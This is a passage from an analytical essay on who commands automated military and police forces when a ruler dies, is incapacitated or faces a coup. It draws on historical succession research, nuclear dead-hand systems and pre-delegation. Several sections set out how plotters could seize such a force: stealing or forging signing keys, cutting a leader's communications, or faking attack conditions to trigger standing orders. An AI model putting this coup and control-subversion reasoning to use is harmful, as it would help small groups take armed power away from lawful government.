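Arrest worked because the city had time to wait. Its network kept running, and no rival was trying to take over the mayor's office. A government that has lost control of its robots during a coup may not have nine days. Detaining the only person who can restore control also does not by itself restore it, because the prisoner may refuse to help or may have set the machines to erase their settings if anyone tries to force a way in.

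Police could arrest Childs partly because they were people outside the system he controlled. Nobody in Rome could arrest the Praetorians in AD 193, because they were the armed force that would have had to do it, and the city waited two months for legions from elsewhere. The more a state automates its police and bodyguards along with its army, and runs them all through the same accounts, the closer its administrators come to the Praetorians' position. A human police force with its own weapons, vehicles and radios would keep arrest possible even if someone else took control of every robot in the capital.

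An administrator who lacks authority can also borrow someone else's. The Praetorians looked for an emperor the Senate could be made to accept, rather than trying to rule themselves, and Julianus was willing to pay. A technician with control of the machines could make the same bargain with a vice-president, a popular general or a crown prince. The police would then receive instructions from two rival governments, and officers sent to arrest the technician would first have to decide which one to obey.

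## Who inherits command when a ruler dies or is disputed

When two people claim to be president, a police officer can wait to see whom the courts, broadcasters and other officers accept, but an automated force has to follow a rule that somebody chose beforehand. Rulers have faced a similar choice for centuries in deciding whether to name an heir, which can be as dangerous as leaving the question open.

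### The succession dilemma

A ruler's supporters stay loyal partly because they expect rewards later. As the ruler ages, those rewards lose value because nobody knows who will be in power to provide them. In 1952 the political scientist John Herz described how members of a regime with no agreed heir start preparing for the struggle they expect when the ruler dies. Some may strike early to get ahead of the others.

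Herz called the opposite danger the "crown-prince problem". The heir gains more than anyone from the ruler's death, and attracts followers who want to be on good terms with the next ruler. Elizabeth I of England refused to name a successor for this reason. She told the Scottish ambassador that her subjects "have their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed". The political scientist Jørgen Møller recounts this in an article for Oxford University Press.

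The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that an eldest son is the safest heir because he is young enough to wait. Suppose a ruler is 50, and he and every possible heir will die at 65. A son of 25 who waits will rule for 25 years. If he attempts a coup now, he will either rule for 40 years or die. If he cares only about his expected years in power, a coup makes sense when its chance of success is above 25/40, or 62.5%. The ruler's brother, aged 45, would get five years by waiting and 20 from a successful coup, so his threshold is only 25%.

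In general, an heir with *L* years to live, under a ruler with *M* years to live, gains from a coup when the chance of success is greater than

*q*(*L* − *M*) / *L*,

where *q* is the chance that a patient heir will actually inherit. If the son thinks the ruler is as likely as not to replace him, *q* is one-half and his threshold falls from 62.5% to about 31%. Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, argues that this kind of fear, more than greed, may drive heirs to rebel. Zhou counts 27 crown princes in China since 221 BC who lost the title. The monarch who removed them, or the next one, executed 21.

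### European monarchs from 1000 to 1800

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested Tullock's argument by collecting data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states and comparing three rules of succession. Under primogeniture the ruler's eldest son inherits, under agnatic seniority the ruler's eldest brother inherits, and in an elective monarchy the elite choose the successor, usually from within the royal family.

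Domestic rivals deposed 16% of monarchs under primogeniture, 49% under election and 57% under agnatic seniority. The study counts murder and death in a civil war as deposition. Reigns averaged 21.6 years under primogeniture, 12.4 under election and 9.1 under agnatic seniority.

Primogeniture became more common over time, but so did parliaments and other things that might protect a king. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore used a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies a monarch's risk of losing the throne at any given point in the reign. The risk was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election when they adjusted only for the date, and about 63% lower when they also adjusted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. For example, a king with a hypothetical risk of 4% a year would have a 56% chance of losing the throne within 20 years. Cutting that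 risk by 75%, to 1% a year, would lower the chance to 18%.

Primogeniture might have been a sign of safety rather than a cause, if only secure kings were able to introduce it. In comparisons of different periods within the same state, the risk was still 66% lower under primogeniture. This rules out lasting differences between countries as the explanation, but a strong king could still have changed the law when the throne was already becoming safer. The study counts a succession law only if at least one heir took the throne under it and lasted a year, so it leaves out laws that failed immediately.

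Tullock's explanation fits the evidence fairly well. Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were at least four times as likely to lose the throne as those whose sons did. But primogeniture also put children and incompetent heirs on the throne, and for the first two or three centuries after a state adopted it, foreign enemies were more likely to depose its kings.

In *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, Kokkonen and Sundell also studied what happened after monarchs died, using data from 28 states over 800 years. Revolts can cause a king's removal as well as result from it, so they focused on natural deaths, whose timing has little to do with politics. Successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, and primogeniture reduced that extra risk.

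### Why most dictatorships survive the dictator

Modern dictatorships usually survive when the dictator dies naturally in office. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* summarises a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 autocrats who died this way between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When leaders left in other ways, 43% of regimes lasted a year. Coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a leader died, compared with 32% of the years in which a leader left in another way.

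This comparison exaggerates how calming a natural death is, because the other departures include coups and revolts, which tend to happen to regimes already in trouble. It also differs from the study of European civil wars, which compared the danger of a succession with that of no succession. A natural death can be riskier than an ordinary year and still much safer than a coup. Møller's remark that many dictatorships do not outlive their first leader is harder to reconcile with the 87%.

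Frantz and Kendall-Taylor think regimes survive a ruler's death because the people around the ruler want to keep their positions, and agreeing on a replacement is the easiest way to do so. Where power was highly personal, with no strong party or army behind the leader, 22% of regimes collapsed, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions. A ruler whose machines had made the party and the officer corps unnecessary would probably leave a more fragile regime.

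A written succession rule may help keep a handover peaceful. In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) finds that African autocracies whose constitutions name the vice-president as successor are more likely to have peaceful transitions. A vice-president has money and staff, which discourages rivals from challenging the handover, while naming someone with no power base is ineffective. Tanzania's constitution, which Meng describes in *Constraining Dictatorship*, has such a rule. When President John Magufuli died in March 2021, Vice-President Samia Suluhu Hassan took office two days after his death was announced.

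However, rulers may be more likely to appoint vice-presidents when they already feel safe. In a working paper covering 103 countries, Sharman estimates the risk of a coup in each year and finds that autocracies are less likely to have a vice-president when that risk is high. Some of the peace that Meng observes could therefore have come before the rule.

A ruler with an automated army would need fewer supporters, and so would have less reason to reassure them by naming an heir. The ruler would also have more to fear from an heir, who might obtain the command credentials.

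### Four rules for whom to obey

Medieval lawyers dealt with the death of kings by separating the person from the office. They held that the king had a natural body, which died, and a political body, which did not, so the heir's reign could begin at once. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, by Kokkonen and Sundell, quotes Thomas Hobbes, who called the right of succession an "artificial eternity". People applied the distinction between person and office by agreeing whom to call king. The designers of an automated force would have to build some version of it into the machines, and they have at least four options.

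- **A named person.** The machines accept orders only from one individual, whom they recognise by a personal key, a face or a fingerprint.
- **An office.** The machines obey the president, whoever that is. An AI model in each machine works out who holds the office from the constitution and the news.
- **The holder of a key.** The machines obey any order with a valid signature and make no attempt to find out who signed it.
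- **A certified office-holder.** The machines obey whoever a particular body, such as a court, has certified as president. The body signs a certificate for that person's key and cannot give the machines any other orders.

Suppose a president has a stroke at 6 am and falls into a coma. The deputy president holds the command codes and, on a plain reading of the constitution, takes over. But parliament never confirmed the deputy's appointment, and at noon the highest court rules that the speaker of parliament is acting president. The deputy rejects the ruling and orders the army's 1,000 robots to occupy parliament. The speaker orders them to stay in their depots. The main network, which carries the news and the court's messages, reaches 700 of the robots. The other 300 can communicate only with the deputy's headquarters.

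| Rule | 6 am to noon | After the ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Nobody commands | Nobody commands | Paralysis |
| Office | All 1,000 obey the deputy | 700 obey the speaker, 300 the deputy | Split force |
| Key holder | All 1,000 obey the deputy | All 1,000 obey the deputy | Quick win for the deputy |
| Certified office-holder | Nobody commands | 700 obey the speaker, 300 obey nobody | Delay, then a win for the speaker |

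If the robots obey only the president in person, neither rival can use them against the other. But the robots also can't defend the country, and if the president dies they may never accept another order. A fingerprint or a face would be a bad credential here, because whoever controlled the president's hospital room could use it.

Under the office rule, the force splits because some robots receive the ruling and others do not. Even with the same information, human officers would disagree about what the constitution meant, but copies of one AI model would mostly reach the same answer, though a robot running last year's model might not. Anyone who could send the robots a forged ruling could choose the president. The deputy also commands the whole force for six hours and could use it to surround the court before the judges ruled.

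If the robots check only the key, the ruling makes no difference unless somebody can revoke the deputy's codes. If the speaker's allies have a second copy of the key, the robots will receive two sets of valid orders and may keep switching to whichever came last.

Certification avoids the split, because the 300 isolated robots reject the deputy, who has no certificate. It also prevents the deputy from sending robots to arrest the judges that morning. But a few policemen loyal to the deputy could still arrest them, and if they seized the court's signing key, the deputy could produce a certificate in minutes. The court's key therefore needs as much protection as the president's. If the law let both the court and parliament issue certificates, each might certify a different person, and the force would split.

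### The shooting of President Reagan

On 30 March 1981 John Hinckley shot President Reagan outside a Washington hotel, and Reagan had surgery under general anaesthetic that afternoon. Vice-President George H. W. Bush was on a plane from Texas and reached the White House that evening. Before Bush arrived, Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told reporters "I am in control here" and placed himself next in line after the vice-president, although by law two leaders of Congress come before the secretary of state. Haig also argued with Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, who had told some bomber crews to wait closer to their aircraft.

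The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US constitution lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet declare in writing that the president cannot serve. The vice-president then becomes acting president. White House lawyers had the letters ready on the afternoon Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, but nobody signed them. Reagan therefore kept the powers of the presidency while unconscious, and Vice-President George Bush, who had access to a duplicate of the nuclear briefcase, had no legal authority to act as president.

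Machines that obeyed only Reagan would have had no commander for several hours. The same is true of machines that obeyed the president, since Reagan still held the office. If the machines had obeyed whoever held the key, Bush could have commanded them from the plane, lawfully or not. Certification would have worked if Bush and the cabinet had been willing to sign, but they had political reasons not to suggest that the president was incapable.

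None of this mattered much in 1981, because no enemy attacked and the generals had not received conflicting orders to fire. Designers could prepare an automated force for a similar situation by giving the deputy a limited credential that works at once. The deputy might then be able to order the robots to defend a border but not to enter the capital, and full command would have to wait for a certificate. The limit should depend on the robots' location rather than the stated purpose of the order, because a deputy who wanted more power could describe protesters as foreign infiltrators.

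### The handover of January 2021

Outgoing US presidents usually attend their successor's inauguration, where the officer carrying the nuclear briefcase begins accompanying the new president. On the morning of 20 January 2021, Donald Trump, who had refused to concede the election, instead flew to Florida with one briefcase, while a second was in Washington for Joe Biden. At noon, when Trump's term ended under the constitution, his code card stopped working and Biden's started working. Biden had taken the oath about twelve minutes early, but the switch still happened at noon.

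The officers who managed the nuclear codes treated them as belonging to the office of president. Trump took the briefcase to Florida, but this did not extend his time in command, and nobody had to get his card back. Command of an automated force could change hands in the same way if the president's credential expired when the term ended.

The US transfer of power in January 2021 was an easy test in some respects. Everyone had known the date for years, the courts had rejected the challenges to the result, and Congress had confirmed it on 7 January, hours after rioters drove its members from the chamber. Møller attributes the outcome to courts, justice officials and local Republicans who resisted pressure to overturn the vote. A president who controlled the root key could have ignored all of them and still commanded the machines.

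Democracies also have to change commanders often. Cornell, Knutsen and colleagues, in *The Changing of the Guard*, find that some relatively democratic systems have had a higher overall probability of succession-related civil war than some autocracies, mainly because they replace leaders more often. If each transfer of credentials had a 1% chance of going badly wrong (an invented figure), a country that made one every four years would have about a 22% chance of at least one failure in a century, compared with about 4% for a dictatorship that made one every 25 years.

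### Ukraine's inherited warheads

Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president on 25 December 1991 and passed his nuclear briefcase to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. The Soviet Union ceased to exist the next day. Machines programmed to obey the Soviet president would have had no commander, and a Soviet court that certified office-holders would also have ceased to exist.

Ukraine became independent with roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. On 30 December 1991 the former Soviet republics agreed that the Russian president would decide on any use of nuclear weapons with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. But Moscow kept control of the launch codes and the command network. In 1992 Ukraine claimed administrative control of the forces on its soil and asked their officers to swear loyalty to Ukraine,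 but crews that took the oath still could not launch a missile without codes from Moscow.

Holding the missiles still gave Ukraine some power. Its troops could guard them and probably disable them, and Ukrainian factories had built some of them, so Ukraine might eventually have replaced the controls. Doing so would have taken time and money and made enemies of both Russia and the United States. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in return for security assurances, and the last of them left for Russia in 1996.

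A region that broke away with an automated brigade in its depots would be in a similar position, and possibly a worse one. Moscow had little use for long-range missiles in a dispute with the country where they were based, but the old capital could order ground robots that still accepted its key to attack the new government. The new government would have to cut the robots' power or physically disable them before that order came, then install its own root key.

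### Iran's unseen supreme leader

Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, died in an air strike on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him about a week later. By 4 June nobody had seen Mojtaba in public. According to Space War's *Is Iran's new supreme leader taking up the reins of power?*, Iran's president and a senior general reported meeting him, and about a dozen written statements had appeared in his name. In July Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that his whereabouts were still unknown and that he had sent no message even to the main ceremonies of his father's funeral.

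Khamenei's office continued to function. Sharifi, in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, describes six military appointments made in 48 hours to fill gaps left by the deaths of senior commanders. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many decisions the leader makes himself. Iranian generals can ask to see him, or ask a colleague who has. Machines that checked only his cryptographic key would accept orders from an aide who had borrowed it, even after his death if his staff kept it secret. If the machines also required a certificate that a court or council renewed each month in his presence, his staff could keep using the key after his death for only a few weeks, unless the court or council was complicit.

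### Does handing over credentials create a crown prince?

In Zhou's model the heir gathers power over many years, and the ruler watches and can dismiss an heir who becomes too strong. Conflict is most likely in the middle of this period. It is unlikely early on, when the heir is weak, and near the end, when a dying ruler no longer wants a replacement. A fixed order of succession can increase the danger, because it may force the ruler to accept an heir who is already powerful.

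A full set of command credentials would make an heir powerful immediately. The 25-year-old son in Tullock's argument needed a 62.5% chance of success to gain from a coup. With only a few friends in the army, he might have a 20% chance and decide to wait. If the credentials raised his chance to 90%, he would do better to attempt the coup immediately. The ruler, knowing this, would not hand them over.

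Li, Yu and Zhang (2015) argue in *Successor's Dilemma* that dictators appoint successors only when they can remove them, and find support for this in data on 169 long-serving dictators. For command credentials, that would mean giving the heir a limited key that the ruler can revoke, while the ruler keeps the root key.

Nursultan Nazarbayev tried something similar with human institutions in Kazakhstan. In 2019 he gave the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but remained the more powerful of the two as chairman of the Security Council. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) recounts how Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested his allies during mass protests in January 2022, and how the rest of the elite quickly declared their loyalty to Tokayev. If Nazarbayev had held the root key to an automated army, the elite's change of sides might not have been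 enough to remove him.

A ruler who keeps the root key until death has to arrange for it to pass to someone. One way is to give the heir a key that stays inactive until the ruler dies or becomes incapacitated. The heir cannot use it while the ruler is well, but would gain by bribing a doctor to declare the ruler unfit. A timer avoids relying on doctors by activating the heir's key if the ruler fails to sign in for a set period. But plotters could isolate the ruler and wait for the timer to run out. In August 1991, Soviet coup plotters held Gorbachev incommunicado for about three days. A two-day timer would have given command to Vice-President Gennady Yanaev, the coup's figurehead. A seven-day timer would not have run out, but it could leave the forces without a commander for up to a week after a ruler dies.

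An inactive key also changes the advice that follows from Meng's research. A vice-president needs staff and money to take over from a dead ruler, but both make a living ruler nervous. If command of the machines passed automatically on the ruler's death, the heir could be weak until then and strong immediately afterwards. This arrangement might also protect the ruler from other rivals. *The Prince--or Better No Prince?* uses a game-theoretic model to show that an appointed heir, though dangerous, can help protect a ruler against other challengers. A general who killed the ruler would face an heir with a working key. However, the heir would still have a motive to kill the ruler and could take command by hiring an assassin instead of raising an army.

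### Could an AI enforce a dead ruler's wishes?

Rulers have often tried to control who holds power after their death. Louis XIV of France left a will that limited the powers of the future regent, Philippe d'Orléans, and gave command of the royal household troops to the Duke of Maine, one of the king's illegitimate sons. The day after Louis died on 1 September 1715, the Parlement of Paris, the city's highest court, set the will aside, and Orléans took full power. The troops accepted the decision. If machines had guarded the palace and checked only for Maine's credential, they would have obeyed him despite the court's ruling.

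Locking in one heir is the simplest case, since the machines only have to accept that heir's key and refuse any replacement. But the heir may not do what the ruler wanted. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969. The prince promised to preserve the regime, then helped turn Spain into a democracy after Franco died in 1975. An army that obeyed Franco's chosen heir would have accepted the move to democracy.

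To prevent it, Franco would have needed machines that checked each of the new king's orders against his own wishes. An AI model could do this roughly, by comparing each order with the ruler's will, letters and speeches, but it would then have a veto over every later ruler. Someone would also have to decide what the dead ruler would have thought about events he never foresaw. Different models, or the same model with different documents, could give different answers, so whoever chose the documents would have considerable influence over the result.

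Living people would also try to change the model. The heir would control the treasury, the engineers and probably the training pipeline, and would have every reason to order a retrained version. The ruler could prevent this by having the root key destroyed, so that nobody could approve an update. The force would then stay loyal, but its operators could not correct a navigation error, respond to a new kind of jamming, or replace the signature algorithm if somebody found a way to forge signatures. If the ruler left the key with trusted guardians instead, the force's obedience would depend on those people and their successors.

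## Force that can act after its leaders are gone

Iran took about a week to replace Ali Khamenei after an air strike killed him. A state under nuclear attack might have less than an hour to respond. If only its leader could order a response, an enemy might hope to prevent one by killing the leader first. Several nuclear states have therefore set up dead-hand systems, which allow the use of force after an enemy has killed the leaders or cut them off.

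Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy values destroying a government at 1 and counts retaliation as a loss of 10. A surprise attack is then worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is below 10%. If only the president can order retaliation, and the attack is 95% likely to kill the president in time, that chance is 5% and the enemy attacks. If surviving officers can also retaliate, and would succeed 60% of the time, the enemy expects to lose far more than it gains. Leaders who trust surviving officers to retaliate also have less reason to fire on a doubtful radar warning, because waiting no longer risks losing the chance to reply.

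### How Perimeter works

The best-known dead-hand system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed in the 1970s and early 1980s. Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) describes how it fitted into Soviet nuclear command. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* adds details from Valery Yarynich, who helped build it. Together, the two sources describe the following steps.

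1. The leaders activate the system. In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. In a crisis, the leaders can use their briefcase terminals to send a "preliminary command", which opens the communication channels and authorises a reserve command post to act under certain conditions.
2. Sensors register signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as seismic shock, radiation and air pressure.
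3. The reserve post tries to contact the leadership and the General Staff's central command post, and has to establish that both are gone.
4. The duty crew at the reserve post decides whether to launch.
5. Command rockets take off and transmit the launch order by radio directly to the nuclear missiles, bypassing every headquarters in between.

Leaders could send the preliminary command on fairly weak evidence and then wait, because it is not an order to fire. One of Podvig's interviewees said the designers of Soviet nuclear command wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

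American intelligence watched a test on 13 November 1984 without at first understanding it. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system being tested. The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the unlocking codes, which let the station act without further orders. The station then sent the launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar in southern Russia. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo toward a test range in Kamchatka.

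### Was it ever fully automatic?

Blair called Perimeter a "doomsday machine" that could launch thousands of warheads automatically, and the name stuck. But his account has a small team at the radio station carrying out "certain mechanical procedures". In a discussion under *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig objected that Blair had mixed up two questions. He argued that missiles could launch without any action by the crews near their silos, but that this didn't mean a machine could decide to start the launch.

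The people who worked on the system contradict one another. Hines (1995) interviewed several of them soon after the Cold War for *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*.

- Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's defence industry department, described command rockets with two triggers. Leaders could launch them directly, or could release control to sensors that would launch them without further human action. He said the rockets were operational by the early 1980s.
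- Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, also said that the automatic trigger existed, but that leaders would switch it on only in a crisis.
- Andrian Danilevich, who spent 26 years on the General Staff, said his side had considered an automatic system and rejected it because it could start a war by accident.
- Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, and that the chief of the General Staff had turned it down on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who told Hines that it existed.

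*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) leaves open whether the Soviet Union had a fully automated retaliatory system. An internal paper from 1985 is better evidence than the officials' memories. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's defence industry department, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". He is unlikely to have written this if the missile forces already had one. Podvig concludes that Soviet nuclear command never operated in an automatic mode and that somebody would still have had to assess the situation.

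A *Wired* article quoted in *The Doomsday Machine* (2009) describes launch authority bypassing the normal layers of command and passing to whoever was on duty in the bunker. It is unknown whether the crew would have had to make a real judgement or just work through a checklist.

Belyakov's proposal included notifying the adversary when the system was switched on. The Soviet Union never told the United States about Perimeter, so it cannot have done much to deter an American attack. It could still reassure Soviet leaders that they did not have to fire first.

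Russia seems to have kept Perimeter. In 2016 one of the twelve divisions of its missile forces, at Yurya, north-east of Moscow, operated the system's command rockets. Podvig thinks some procedures may be different today but the basic ones have probably not changed. No public evidence shows whether Russia has since added an automatic mode.

### Eisenhower's advance instructions

The United States relied on pre-delegation, which gives subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach the leadership. President Eisenhower signed an authorisation in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) gave the public its first documentary proof.

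According to the National Security Archive, a few senior officers, including the commanders of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, could decide to use nuclear weapons if, for example, the Soviet Union launched missiles at American territory and nobody could reach the president. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces instructions that apply only if both conditions are met: a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred", confirmed through procedures the president had approved, and it is impossible to communicate with the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

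Some of these attacks could be called off, though not those by ballistic missile. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* shows that the Atlantic commander had to warn the crews of manned forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. Censors have removed many of the operative passages, so it is unclear from the published text who could have issued the recall if the president was dead.

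According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower worried that commanders would pass their authority to use nuclear weapons further down the ranks, for instance to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval. If three commanders each authorised four subordinates, fifteen people could start a nuclear war. Blair believed that versions of these arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s.

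### Britain's letters of last resort

British prime ministers decide in advance, and in secret, what their nuclear missile submarines should do if the country's leaders are gone. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine's captain, and the crew locks the letter in a safe inside another safe. Forces News lists four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. This list is widely repeated but has little official support. In July 2026, as Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, the Ministry of Defence said in response to a freedom-of-information request that it held no record of the options (Pashby, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*).

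A British submarine crew opens its letter of last resort only after concluding that Britain has been attacked and that no orders are coming, according to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026). The crew reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. British submarines need no code from shore to launch their missiles, so nothing outside the boat would physically stop a crew that had reached the wrong conclusion.

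A prime minister can cancel the instruction by writing a new letter, and when the next one takes office the old letters are destroyed unopened. A submarine on patrol presumably cannot swap letters until it returns to port, so a former prime minister's instructions may remain in force at sea for some weeks. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024) argues that the letters matter far less than people assume. They do have one advantage as a deterrent, because a prime minister who has ordered no retaliation deters an enemy as well as one who has ordered it, as long as nobody finds out.

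### North Korea's 2022 law

A published North Korean law of 8 September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over the country's nuclear weapons. But if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, the law requires that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The threat is aimed at South Korea and the United States, which have practised strikes on the North Korean leadership in joint exercises.

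Kim decides on the plan, but it is unclear who would carry it out. The law creates a command organisation to assist him, but APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* predicts that its role will be very nominal. "Automatically" could mean that a machine fires the weapons, or that officers have orders to fire without waiting. If it means officers, Kim has to give them real power to fire without him, which is awkward in what 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) calls a "highly personalized governing system".

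The law requires much weaker evidence than Eisenhower did. The command system only has to be in danger, so a strike could be launched while Kim was still alive and before any nuclear weapon had exploded. A conventional missile that hit a communications bunker might be enough. The quoted provision also doesn't name anyone who could stop the strike. *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use*, in Lincoln Daily News, cites analysts who warned that giving launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis would raise the risk of a catastrophic miscalculation. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, thought that automation at lower levels could make a crisis less stable.

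This rule was probably not new in 2026, although several news outlets reported that May that North Korea had just adopted it. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* attributes the news to a South Korean intelligence briefing about an assembly session in March. But the key sentence quoted in IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* closely matches the 2022 law.

### Standing orders in a coup

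A president with an automated army could use the same idea against assassins. The president might announce that if they die violently, the army's robots will guard parliament and the ministries and reject any new commander until a court certifies one. A plotter who wanted command of the robots would then gain little from the murder.

This deterrent is weaker than the nuclear one. Missiles threaten a country whose location is known, but a poisoner may never be identified, and may be the heir or the chief of staff. The robots can deny such a person immediate command, but they can't punish the poisoner without an identification.

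Pre-delegation could give coup plotters command of the force. If a standing order had given the defence minister command of an automated Soviet army whenever the president was unreachable, Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov and the other plotters of August 1991 would have gained formally valid command by cutting Mikhail Gorbachev's telephone lines. Eisenhower's rules would have prevented this because they also required a confirmed nuclear attack. A coup has no equally clear sign, since gunfire at a palace could come from attackers, loyal guards or an exercise.

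False news of a leader's death can have the same effect as cutting the leader's communications. The German plotters of July 1944 announced that Hitler was dead, but they had to persuade officers who could telephone and check. If an automated force had had a standing order to act once its leaders were gone, the plotters would only have had to satisfy the order's conditions.

A loosely worded order might also be used against a lawful successor. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon, robots instructed to act whenever the president's command was in danger could have treated the judges as the danger. Even a carefully worded order can remain in force if a president forgets to withdraw it before leaving office, and the robots may then defend that president against the next. Britain avoids most of this problem by destroying the old letters. An automated force could do the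 same by letting every standing order expire when the term of the leader who gave it ends, using the rules it already has for recognising a successor.

### A false alarm on a national holiday

Suppose 1,000 robots in a capital have a standing order to protect the government. The order takes effect if the president's office sends no signed "all well" signal for an hour and microphones near the palace detect explosions. The robots then close the bridges, surround the palace and parliament, and stop any armed group that approaches. Only a message signed with the president's key can cancel the order.

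On the evening of a national holiday, the main cable from the palace is out of service for repairs, so the signal goes over the mobile network. Half a million people have come to see the fireworks, and their phones overload the network. The last signal gets through at 9 pm, and the robots move at 10. A police commander sends armed officers to find out why, and the robots treat them as attackers.

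The president is unhurt, hears what is happening within minutes and signs a cancellation, but it doesn't arrive because it has to travel over the same overloaded network. Meanwhile, army officers in other cities hear that armed machines have surrounded the palace. Some conclude that a coup has begun and start deciding which side to join.

Even if both conditions are rarely met by accident, false activations can outnumber correct ones, because real attacks are also rare. If a real attack on the president happens once in 50 years and the system detects 90% of such attacks, there would be 0.018 correct activations a year. If the signal also fails for an hour twice a year, and the microphones happen to detect explosions during 1% of these failures, there would be 0.02 false activations a year, slightly more than half of the total.

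This calculation assumes that the two conditions are unrelated, but crowds bring both fireworks and overloaded networks, and storms bring both thunder and power cuts. If explosions or similar noises accompany 10% of the signal failures, there will be a false activation about every five years, and 92% of all activations will be false.

Similar accidents happened in the Soviet Union. In January 1978 the commander of an early-warning radar site in the Far East was showing it to a senior party official and ran the computer on training data without telling anyone higher up. The data showed a Chinese missile attack, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. According to Podvig, an army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

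### What kept Soviet false alarms from becoming launches

In September 1983 a satellite system wrongly reported several American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm to be false, and many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks these accounts exaggerate the danger because, even if Petrov's superiors had believed the alarm, they would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions.

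Prior activation would help in the holiday example too. If the president switches the standing order on for only two weeks a year, when trouble seems likely, false activations fall from one every five years to about one every 130 years. But the order then gives no protection for the other 50 weeks. Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which would give them time to switch the system on, but coup plotters try to strike when nobody expects it. The president could also switch the order on for bad reasons, such as just before an election they expected to lose.

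Human crews were another safeguard. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, because the staff at the others recognised that the order was a mistake. Thirty automated brigades running the same software would probably all have obeyed if the order had passed their checks.

In the holiday example, a duty crew with a window could have seen the fireworks. A government can usually wait for people to look, because it does not have missiles arriving in half an hour. But plotters could bribe or capture crew members, either to activate the standing order or to keep it from taking effect.

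In the example, only the president could cancel the order, which was a weakness because the president could not get a message through. Letting the defence minister cancel it as well would have ended the false alarm sooner, but it would also let a disloyal minister switch off the robots before the coup. A cancel button on each robot would work without a network, but attackers could also press it.

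Designers could limit the harm from a false alarm by having the standing order send the robots back to their depots instead of into the city. The robots would then refuse all orders until a court had certified who was in command. On the holiday evening, nobody would have been shot and the bridges would have stayed open. But plotters with a few hundred soldiers of their own could exploit such an order by cutting the palace cable, setting off a few explosions and waiting for the government's robots to leave.

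## Secrecy and speed compared with human militaries

Plotters who mean to steal a key or fake an attack have to keep the plan secret until they act. This should be easier with an automated force, because fewer people need to take part. Stix and colleagues contrast traditional coups, which need many conspirators, with one that a small group could carry out using very advanced AI.

### The chance that somebody talks

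If each of *n* participants independently has a probability *p* of betraying the plot, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With an illustrative *p* of 2%, sixty participants have about a 70% chance of exposure and five have about a 10% chance.

Only people who know about the plot beforehand count towards *n*. Most of the soldiers who marched on 20 July 1944 thought they were putting down a coup, so a large column of troops may contain few conspirators. If a human coup needs only fifteen people who know the plan, its chance of exposure is 26%, and needing only five is a much smaller advantage.

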